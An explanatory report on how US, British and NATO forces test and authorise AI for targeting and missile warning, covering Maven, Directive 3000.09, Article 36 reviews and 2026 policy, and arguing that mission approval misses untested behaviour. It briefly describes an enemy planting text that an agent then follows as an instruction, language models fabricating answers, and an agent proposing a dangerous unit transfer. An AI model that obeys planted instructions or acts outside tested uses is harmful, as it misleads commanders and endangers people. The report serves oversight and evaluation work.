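# Testing and authorising military decision-support and early-warning AI before deployment

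## What these systems do and how they enter service

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and gives staff officers an assessment, a ranking or a set of options, while a person formally decides. An early-warning system is the chain of sensors, software and people that detects and assesses a possible attack, especially a missile attack. Armed forces had both long before machine learning, but AI models do a growing share of the work. The US defence department (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026. Its officials gave that figure to the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, for the report *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October.

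Each of these uses requires authorisation, which is a responsible official's decision that a force may put a system to a stated use. That decision should rest on evidence of how the system behaves. The evidence available depends a good deal on where the software sits in the chain.

### From a missile launch to the president

Missiles are easiest to spot from space while their engines burn. American satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat, and crews of the 2nd Space Warning Squadron in Colorado analyse and validate the signal before passing it on. In September 2026, the Space Force retired the last two satellites from the oldest group, the Defense Support Program, which dated from 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The newer Space-Based Infrared System remains in service.

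Heat alone is weak evidence of a missile launch, since the same sensors register forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the directive that sets out the squadrons' duties, acknowledges that satellite data cannot by themselves give unambiguous strategic warning. Seven ground-based radars, which work on a different physical principle, provide confirmation.

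The next step is data fusion, which merges reports from several sensors into one account of one event. A joint operations centre does this around the clock with data from space and from the ground, according to U.S. Space Forces - Space's *Missile Warning Center*. The command centre of NORAD, the air-defence command shared by the United States and Canada, also receives the sensor reports. According to U.S. Air Force budget papers, NORAD's software correlates launch reports with air-surveillance data from certified sources so that the command can assess what sort of attack, if any, is under way.

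A person has traditionally decided whether an event is a threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the procedure of the mid-1980s. When sensors detected a launch, NORAD's command director immediately spoke to the sensor sites, the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference line, and the director told everyone on it whether the launch threatened North America. Crews did this regularly because foreign launches were routine. Today the warning centres send their assessments to the president, the defence secretary, the Canadian prime minister and senior commanders.

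A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). A president who wanted to retaliate before the missiles landed would have less than 10 minutes to decide. In a minute-by-minute estimate by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, radars confirm the attack 10 to 15 minutes in, and the president has until about minute 17 to hear the briefing and deliberate.

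Little public information exists about AI in nuclear warning and command. Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which national leaders keep control of nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on that network cites an estimate of 250 separate systems. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* states that simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors and may spread to decision-support tools. It names no particular sensor, so the claim is hard to check.

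In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for fusion software that would merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the software must produce results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst who checks each one, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated workflow. A contractor can demonstrate the required speed in a bench test, but accuracy about real attacks is much harder to demonstrate because there are so few of them. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, says faster analysis could still leave leaders more time to think, so long as it does not produce false alarms.

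### From intelligence feeds to a list of targets

Decision support covers a wider range of tasks. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) includes AI systems that humans use to make decisions, but excludes physical control, such as steering a missile in its last seconds. The proposed uses it lists include mapping enemy forces, matching weapons to targets, planning resupply and forecasting the outcome of a battle.

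Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical targeting case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask the system for priority targets. It draws on intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again, limiting the search to aircraft and weapons already in the area. The new option involves a bigger blast, so the system raises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the expected harm against the chance that the target escapes. People decide at every stage, but they choose from entries that the software has already selected and ranked.

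The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of how the system works.

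The platform first gathers data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models then search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. A user who selects a target sees which aircraft or other weapons could reach it, ranked by a recommendation algorithm, and can compare their time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike in the same interface and watch the result through the same feeds. The platform also uses language models to answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help draft courses of action.

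CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the figures it cites cover speed and staffing and do not measure rigour.

Maven's largest use so far was in Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026. Citing the Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used the platform to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says it helped strike more than 1,000 in the same period. Published accounts do not consistently distinguish between targets listed and targets hit. Defence officials said more than 2,000 targets were identified and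 bombed in the first 96 hours, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days at a May conference covered in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, and repeated the figure in September. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, together well under half of that total.

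A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next, and that daily traffic at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the short fragments of text that language models read and write. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

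These figures measure only volume. An evaluator would also want to know how many recommended targets were wrong and how many of those errors the staff caught, but the officials gave neither number. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the AI systems his command was using. On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence. Breaking Defense did not link that error to Maven, and the Pentagon declined to give the publication specific examples of what the software had produced in Iran.

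### Classifiers, language models and agents

"AI" in a platform like Maven covers at least three different things, and they call for different tests.

A narrow classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. The model that draws the yellow boxes is close to this. It takes an image and returns locations, labels and usually a score. A tester can collect images for which the right answer is known, run the model and count the misses and false detections. Doing well on this test does not guarantee good results on a new landscape, but everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake.

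A general-purpose language model has no such fixed list of outputs. Claude, made by the company Anthropic, has supplied Maven's language functions. It is what the Brennan Center calls a foundation model, one trained on massive datasets to perform general tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The same model can summarise a report, translate an intercept or propose a plan of attack, but a good score on summarising is weak evidence that it plans attacks well. Probasco and colleagues worry about products marketed as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because operators will use them for tasks that nobody has validated. The model that a system runs on may also change. Kane and Chaudhry report that, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors allowed on its most highly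 classified networks from one to eight.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, chooses an action such as querying a database or running code, reads the result and chooses again. Many agents also keep a memory of notes or records that carries over from one step or session to the next. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on its tools, permissions and memory as well as on the model. An agent that can send orders can do much more damage than one with the same model that can only read files. Maven's users can already build their own agents with a component that Palantir calls Agent Studio, so some of the agents in use will have been built after the platform was tested.

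### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Test and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging that data against stated criteria. The usual American process for bringing a system into service includes two rounds of it.

Developmental testing determines whether a system meets its technical specification. Engineers from the contractor and the programme office (the government team that manages the purchase) do most of it. To test an object detector, they would run it on images not used in its training, measure its error rates, and check that the software works on the intended network and keeps up with incoming data.

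Operational testing establishes whether typical users can do the mission with the system under realistic conditions. Testers give it to ordinary analysts who have patchy communications and face an opponent trying to deceive them. The Federation of American Scientists wants AI trials for nuclear command to include operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Each armed service has its own testing organisation, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. A Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the larger programmes and reports on them to the defence secretary and Congress. A system can pass earlier tests and fail operational testing, for instance if the detector is accurate but presents so many boxes that analysts stop looking at them.

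After that, an official decides whether to field the system, or issue it to units for real use. Software also needs an authority to operate, a separate permission to run on military networks that depends mainly on cybersecurity. Stanley called this permission, and the interim authority to test that can precede it, a bottleneck. He said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that the whole path from a public call for proposals to authority to operate could take 18 months.

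Systems do not always follow this sequence in practice. It is meant for programmes of record, which are formally approved acquisition programmes with their own place in the budget. Maven already had tens of thousands of users when Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered in March 2026 that it become one. That does not mean that Maven went untested, and Stanley has said that his office tests its algorithms diligently. The missile-warning network is more strictly controlled, at least on paper, with the Missile Warning Center controlling changes to it and overseeing its operational testing. AI programmes, meanwhile, are under pressure to move quickly. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release, and a board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

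People often use "testing" to mean three separate jobs: testing, evaluation and determination. In the test, engineers might show a detector 1,000 images that each contain one military vehicle and record that it finds 930. An evaluator then compares that result with the requirement, say 90 percent, and checks which conditions the test covered. If every image showed open desert in daylight, the evaluator should report that the detector meets the requirement in those conditions and that nobody knows how well it works in a city at night. An official then reads the evaluation and determines how the detector may be used. The official might allow analysts in one desert theatre to use it to choose which images to look at first, but not to nominate targets.

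Contractors, government engineers and military users do the testing. Analysts in the programme offices and the services' test organisations do the evaluation, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them for the larger programmes. For AI, according to GAO, Stanley's office also sets policy and guidance, which the services and agencies carry out. An acquisition official, the official who grants network access or a commander makes the determination, depending on what needs permission.

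The official who authorises a system has usually run none of the tests, and is accountable for uses that the tests may not have covered. What must that official know before approving it?

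## What each form of military approval certifies

American forces have several forms of approval, each with its own signatory and body of evidence, and "cleared" can refer to any of them. Six matter for the systems described above: the security authorisation to run on a network, the acceptance of a software release, the operational test report, the legal review, the senior review of autonomous weapons, and the commander's decision to use the system. A system can have one of these without having any of the others.

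### Network access and software acceptance

An authorising official, a senior person who answers for the security of the network, grants the authority to operate. The official judges whether the software would expose the network or its data to an unacceptable risk of theft, tampering or breakdown. Security staff supply a plan listing the protective controls, an assessment of whether those controls work, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. For a language model, the staff would check where it runs, who can access it, whether it can send data off the network, and whether the company that made it can read what users type.

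None of this paperwork has to show that the model's answers are right. The controls are meant to prevent leaks and crashes, so a model that mistakes half of all fuel trucks for missile launchers can still satisfy all of them.

The vendor clearances of May 2026, which raised the number of frontier AI companies on the most highly classified networks to eight, are permissions of this sort. Each clearance allows a company's models to run on those networks. It doesn't measure how well the models read an intercept or compare strike options, so the eight companies' models could differ widely at these tasks and still have the same clearance.

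Software acceptance certifies that a release does what the contract specified and that its known defects are tolerable. The contractor delivers software in releases, and someone on the government side, usually the programme manager, must accept each one. They base the decision on test results against the specification, security scans and a list of open bugs.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 adds rules for code written with AI help. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat such code as unverified and review it for vulnerabilities, logical errors and safety implications. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. The team also records the models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test the software, and includes this record in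 the evidence package for the release.

These rules make sense for AI that writes software, but they help much less with AI inside the finished product. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which nobody can review line by line. The programme manager could accept a release whose code has hardly changed but whose new model ranks the same targets in a different order. Acceptance testing would catch this only if the specification included a test of the ranking.

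### Test reports and legal reviews

An operational test report is evidence about a system more than permission to field it, although people often treat a good report as permission. The service's test organisation signs the report, and for larger programmes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation writes a separate assessment. The administration's latest budget request would cut the Director's office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The report assesses whether typical users can do the mission, based on trials with real operators, a simulated enemy and records of what went wrong. An official who reads a poor report may still decide to field the system.

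The test report covers only what the test plan covered. Testers who watched analysts use a platform to find vehicles in drone video have learned almost nothing about the same platform's proposals for which bridge to bomb.

Lawyers do the legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require lawyers to review new weapons before it acquires them.

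The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether a user can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They work from a description of the weapon, its intended use, and test data on its accuracy and effects. They do not decide whether any particular attack is lawful. For example, a rifle easily passes the review even though a soldier could use it to shoot a prisoner. Reviewing the weapon separately from its use works well for rifles, because they behave predictably and the soldier is plainly responsible for any misuse, but it works less well for software that may itself cause an attack to hit the wrong people.

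### The senior review and the commander

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the most demanding approval process. The policy was first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

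Before fielding, these officials must verify seven things:

- The design, training and procedures have been shown in practice to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- Safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, along with a way of monitoring changes in the environment, the input data and the use.
- Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves.
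- Operators and commanders have adequate training on what the system can and cannot do.
- Trained operators can readily understand the interface and switch functions on and off.
- Any use of AI will be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.
- Lawyers have completed their review.

An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole process if there is an urgent military need. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that protect crewed ships by shooting down incoming missiles.

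This list of evidence is much better than anything an authorising official sees, but it has weaknesses. Liang points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined, so the officials must decide for themselves what counts. The review also centres on the intended mission, targets and environment. The closest the directive comes to requiring a search for what else the weapon might do is its call for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" during testing, but it specifies neither a method for that analysis nor when testers have done enough of it.

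The commander's decision comes last. Under the directive, the heads of the combatant commands, such as Central Command, must use these weapons in a way that fits their design, testing, certification and operator training. The commander decides whether to use this system for this mission now, with the help of the rules of engagement, current intelligence, advice from a military lawyer and the staff's experience with the tool.

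Commanders are poorly placed to question the quality of the earlier testing, and mostly take it on trust, as they would with an aircraft engine. Yet the Pentagon puts the responsibility on them. A defence official told the news site NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That seems right as a statement about legal responsibility, but it means that the people who answer for the outcome may have seen less of the test evidence than anyone else who approved the system.

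### Why software that only recommends falls outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines, cyber capabilities, or autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

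Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive excludes cyber capabilities because other policies already governed them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The directive does not explain why it also excludes systems that are not weapons, but its purpose suggests a reason. It is meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. Software that only makes recommendations cannot use force itself. A person would have to act on its errors before they could lead to an engagement, and the directive treats that person as the safeguard.

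The directive covers some decision support, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets". A ranking algorithm in a tank's fire-control computer therefore falls under the directive, but the same algorithm on a headquarters server, feeding dozens of aircraft and batteries, probably does not. The server case is uncertain because the directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes a weapon's related equipment, and a lawyer could stretch that phrase to cover a targeting platform.

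If such a platform counted as a semi-autonomous weapon, it would not need review by the three senior officials unless it had a mode that its developers intended to be autonomous. But the Department of Defense requires developmental and operational testing of every weapon under the directive, whichever acquisition route it took. It also requires a legal review, further testing after changes, and monitoring for new conditions that call for more tests. Decision-support systems outside the directive get these checks only if another rule requires them.

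Whether a weapon needs senior review also depends heavily on the word "intended". Two weapons can have identical software, yet only one may need the review because one service plans to use the autonomous mode and the other does not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

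### Whether decision support needs a legal review

The same boundary question arises under Article 36, and there it is a real legal dispute.

The case against review starts from the ordinary meaning of "means of warfare". A list of targets does not itself injure anyone. A person reads it, a lawyer advises on the strike, and the weapon used has had its own review. If a list counts as a means of warfare, it is hard to see why a map, a weather forecast or a spreadsheet of fuel stocks would not, and lawyers would soon be reviewing all the office software in a headquarters. Recent American policy on counter-drone equipment tends towards this view. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

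Supporters of review point out that Article 36 covers a "means or method of warfare" as well as a weapon, and the drafters presumably meant the extra words to add something. How a force chooses whom to attack is arguably a method, and the main legal duties apply to that choice: to distinguish civilians from fighters, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to take precautions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The proposal concerns American regulation rather than the meaning of the treaty, but it would also bring the software under review, as a weapon rather than a method.

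The two camps disagree mainly about how much the analyst contributes. The software is mainly a reference, like a map, if the analyst investigates each recommendation from scratch, but its ranking largely determines the selection if the analyst has a minute per target and nothing to check it against. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". At the same hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested that policymakers worry less about how autonomous a system is and ask instead whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Military Times reported both statements in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,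 critics warn* (2026).

The worry about maps and spreadsheets seems answerable, because a state could review only software that nominates or ranks particular people and objects for attack. For that narrow class, the argument for review is stronger than the argument against it. Missile-warning software does not pick targets, and a lawyer could add little to an assessment of how often it raises false alarms. Even for targeting software, a legal review would be only as good as the error rates the testers gave the lawyers, and without those figures the lawyers' approval would mean little.

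### The American rules of 2026

In 2026, the Pentagon's January strategy, the clearance of more vendors in May, and a presidential memorandum in June affected how quickly officials grant these permissions and on what evidence.

The January strategy set the 30-day target for frontier models and gave the board its power to waive non-statutory requirements. The waiver power matters because most of the safeguards described above are policy rather than statute, including Directive 3000.09 and the 2021 memo that set out six tenets of responsible AI for the department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said of the memo, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". Hegseth also ordered in January that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang reads as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

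GAO asked officials on 10 AI projects how they were applying that memo. Most had taken at least initial steps. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage and might reasonably not have had a monitoring plan yet.

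The June document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four policy pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay". The assurance pillar requires agencies to use testing, evaluation, validation and verification to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

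Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", which a test of the declared mission could establish. Robustness means maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this definition requires evidence from beyond the declared mission. The memorandum does not specify how much evidence is needed or who must see it before a system enters service.

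Another clause in the assurance pillar bars any company from disabling or materially changing an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The administration wrote this clause after its dispute with Anthropic, and it mainly concerns control over vendors. It also helps testers, because vendors cannot make earlier test results obsolete by replacing the model without telling the government.

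The memorandum gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House will review these before any publication, and some may stay classified. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. It rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject and its attached guidance. That guidance had required a risk assessment, realistic testing and an independent evaluation for AI uses it classed as high-impact, whether or not they involved a weapon.

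NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. No revised directive appears to have been made public, and Military Times still described the 2023 version as the rule on 16 September. Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update, asking what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

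Congress may limit the Pentagon's control over part of this. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, along with testing criteria. A board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not then waive the review process. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang says it is uncertain whether the Senate text will reach final passage.

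Military doctrine is moving towards systems that do more than recommend. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished revision of the American targeting manual, approved in April, that anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the manual also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A future platform that started engagements on its own would move from decision support into the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, and the senior review would apply.

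### The case for speed

Officials have a serious argument for approving systems faster, because delays put soldiers at risk. A base waiting for paperwork on a drone detector has to face drones without one. Without a new AI tool, the work usually falls to a tired analyst with too much video and a slower process that makes errors of its own. Nobody held that process to the standard of proof that critics want for its replacement. NSPM-11 adds that rivals are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that better tools can make operations more precise and spare civilians.

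The argument is especially strong for frontier models. The best model available at the start of the 18-month approval path that Stanley described would be badly out of date by the end, so the forces would have thorough evidence about a model they no longer wanted. Slow approval can also leave a force dependent on whichever vendor was approved first, which is roughly what happened on the classified networks before May.

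The September counter-drone memorandum turns this into rules. Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse another service's approvals and test results where the component, configuration or use case is the same, and issue interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk. Lawyers should generally finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The memorandum does not authorise violations of law or compromises to safety, according to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

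Much of this is good administration, since two services gain nothing by repeating the same safety test on the same equipment. But a rejection needs a signed explanation that goes to a task force, and the release lists no such requirement for an approval, so an official with doubts and little time has an incentive to approve.

Counter-drone equipment is also unusually well suited to learning in service, because the crew can often see within seconds whether the drone came down. A force that bombs a misidentified building may not find out for months, if ever. Interim approval makes sense where mistakes show up quickly and someone is looking for them. The Pentagon would have to build that monitoring deliberately for target ranking. Fast approval with strong monitoring is a defensible policy, but there is little evidence of that monitoring so far. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office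 struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office meant to help with responsible AI across the department had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026.

### Britain and NATO

JSP 936, the British defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, including software that only advises, so it covers a target-ranking tool even if the tool is not a weapon. Each major defence organisation names a senior officer responsible for its AI, and teams must consider safety, security and ethical risk throughout a system's life, with more scrutiny for riskier uses. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it directly, but whether a target-ranking tool is a "means or method of warfare" remains an open question there too. JSP 936 is internal policy, like its American counterparts, and the public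 has little way of knowing how strictly the ministry applies it.

NATO has less to certify, since its members authorise their own weapons and do their own legal reviews. In 2021 the alliance adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, reliability and traceability, and it later set up a board to turn them into practical standards. It also buys some systems for its own headquarters. In 2025 it acquired a version of Maven for its operational command and announced that the purchase had taken six months from when it stated the requirement. Allied officers now use the same targeting platform, although their governments may disagree about whether it needed a legal review.

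### A language model that ranks targets

Suppose a company's language model receives authority to operate on a secret network in May. Staff officers use it to summarise intelligence reports, which it does well. In July an intelligence cell builds an agent on top of it. Each morning the agent reads the night's detections and intercepts and lists the 50 most valuable targets in order, with a one-sentence justification for each. The cell passes the list to the officers who plan strikes.

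The model has security authorisation. If the agent draws on a new database, a careful authorising official might want to do another review, but only of the connection and who can use it.

The programme manager accepted the platform on which the cell built its agent, but nobody accepted the agent itself because no contractor delivered it. The agent consists of a few paragraphs of instructions and some permissions, and the people involved may never have thought of it as a software release.

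Any operational test report on the platform predates the agent and describes officers summarising documents. If the force holds that advice is not a weapon, no lawyer has reviewed the ranking, although lawyers still advise on individual strikes. The senior officials have no role either, because a person selects each target, but they would have one if the cell connected the list directly to a weapon that could fire without further approval.

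One American rule does cover the change of use. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its life. No one defined or tested target ranking as a use in May. But for software outside Directive 3000.09, none of the six permissions requires an official to confirm that the principle has been met before the cell starts work.

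The commander likes the list and tells the staff to use it, which makes him the only person in this example to have approved the target ranking itself. If he asks how many of the top 50 targets are usually wrong, nobody on the staff can tell him.

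## The gap between mission approval and capability assessment

A mission approval is authorisation based on evidence about one declared task in one declared setting. The platform behind the target-ranking agent had what amounts to a mission approval for summarising intelligence reports. A capability assessment examines what a system can do and how it can fail, including outside its declared task. A force can have excellent evidence for a mission approval without having begun a capability assessment.

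### Defining the gap

A "behaviour" here is a situation together with what the system does in it, so mistaking a fuel truck for a launcher in fog is one behaviour and labelling the truck correctly at noon is another. Let M be the set of behaviours exercised by tests of the declared mission, and let B be the set the system can produce with the data, tools and users it will have in service. The gap, written B \ M, is the set of behaviours the system can produce in service that those tests do not exercise.

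Testers never run every case, so M has to include more than the cases they ran. They usually divide the possible inputs into classes that they expect the system to handle alike, test a few members of each class, and apply the results to the whole class. M includes the untested members if the classes are sound; otherwise, it is smaller than the test report suggests.

B depends on the whole installation. A language model on a laptop with no network connection has a much smaller B than the same model at a headquarters where it can read intercepts and send messages.

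A fixed radar classifier might assign each return one of five labels: aeroplane, helicopter, missile, drone or bird. It cannot answer a question or propose a strike, so B contains only labelled returns. As with the image detector, everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons why such systems are comparatively easy to evaluate: the inputs have known limits, and a different evaluator can repeat the test on the same data.

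The classifier's gap consists of returns unlike any in the test, such as those from a new type of aircraft or those received through enemy jamming. Testers can shrink this kind of gap by testing the system under more demanding conditions. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* guidance calls for stressing a system to at least the limits of its planned mission and, for some systems, beyond normal operating limits.

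Even a small gap can lead to deaths, because its size reflects how much nobody has examined, not how much harm could result. Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew, even though Patriot was, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, a mature, narrow system with decades of testing.

For a general-purpose language model the gap is large, because the model accepts any text and can return any text. Tests of summarising cover only a small part of that range. Evaluators can try to cover the rest with benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues say these scores are often only tenuously linked to performance on real tasks, partly because results change with how people prompt or adapt the model. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models fabricated answers to between 27 and 85 percent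 of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. Newer models may do better, but the rates varied widely with the kind of question.

Giving an agent tools also widens the gap. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing should cover an agent's trajectory, the whole chain of steps it takes, because each step affects the next. An agent that picks one of 10 tools at each of six steps has 10⁶, or one million, possible sequences. An eleventh tool raises the number to about 1.77 million.

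Most of those sequences are pointless, and testers can group many of them together, so the practical problem is smaller than the raw number implies. But grouping is risky. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two transfers of army units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other moves the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the class "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

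New data feeds have a similar effect. An agent that chooses its own sources partly controls its inputs, and an enemy can plant text in a document that the model then follows as an instruction. Approved platforms do gain such features. According to DefenseScoop, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, added newer models, access for other software and custom agents after it launched as an approved service. Each addition enlarges B immediately, but M stays the same until someone runs new tests.

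### The argument from the gap

The case against relying on mission approval alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The evidence behind a mission approval covers the declared tasks.
2. In service, the system can do other things.
3. Some of those things could change a military decision.
4. Therefore mission approval does not show that the system is safe to field.

The conclusion is weaker than "the system is unsafe". It also rests on the unstated assumption that showing a system to be safe requires evidence about all the behaviour that could change a decision. An official could reasonably accept some unexamined risk because the alternative is worse, but the size of that risk would still be unknown.

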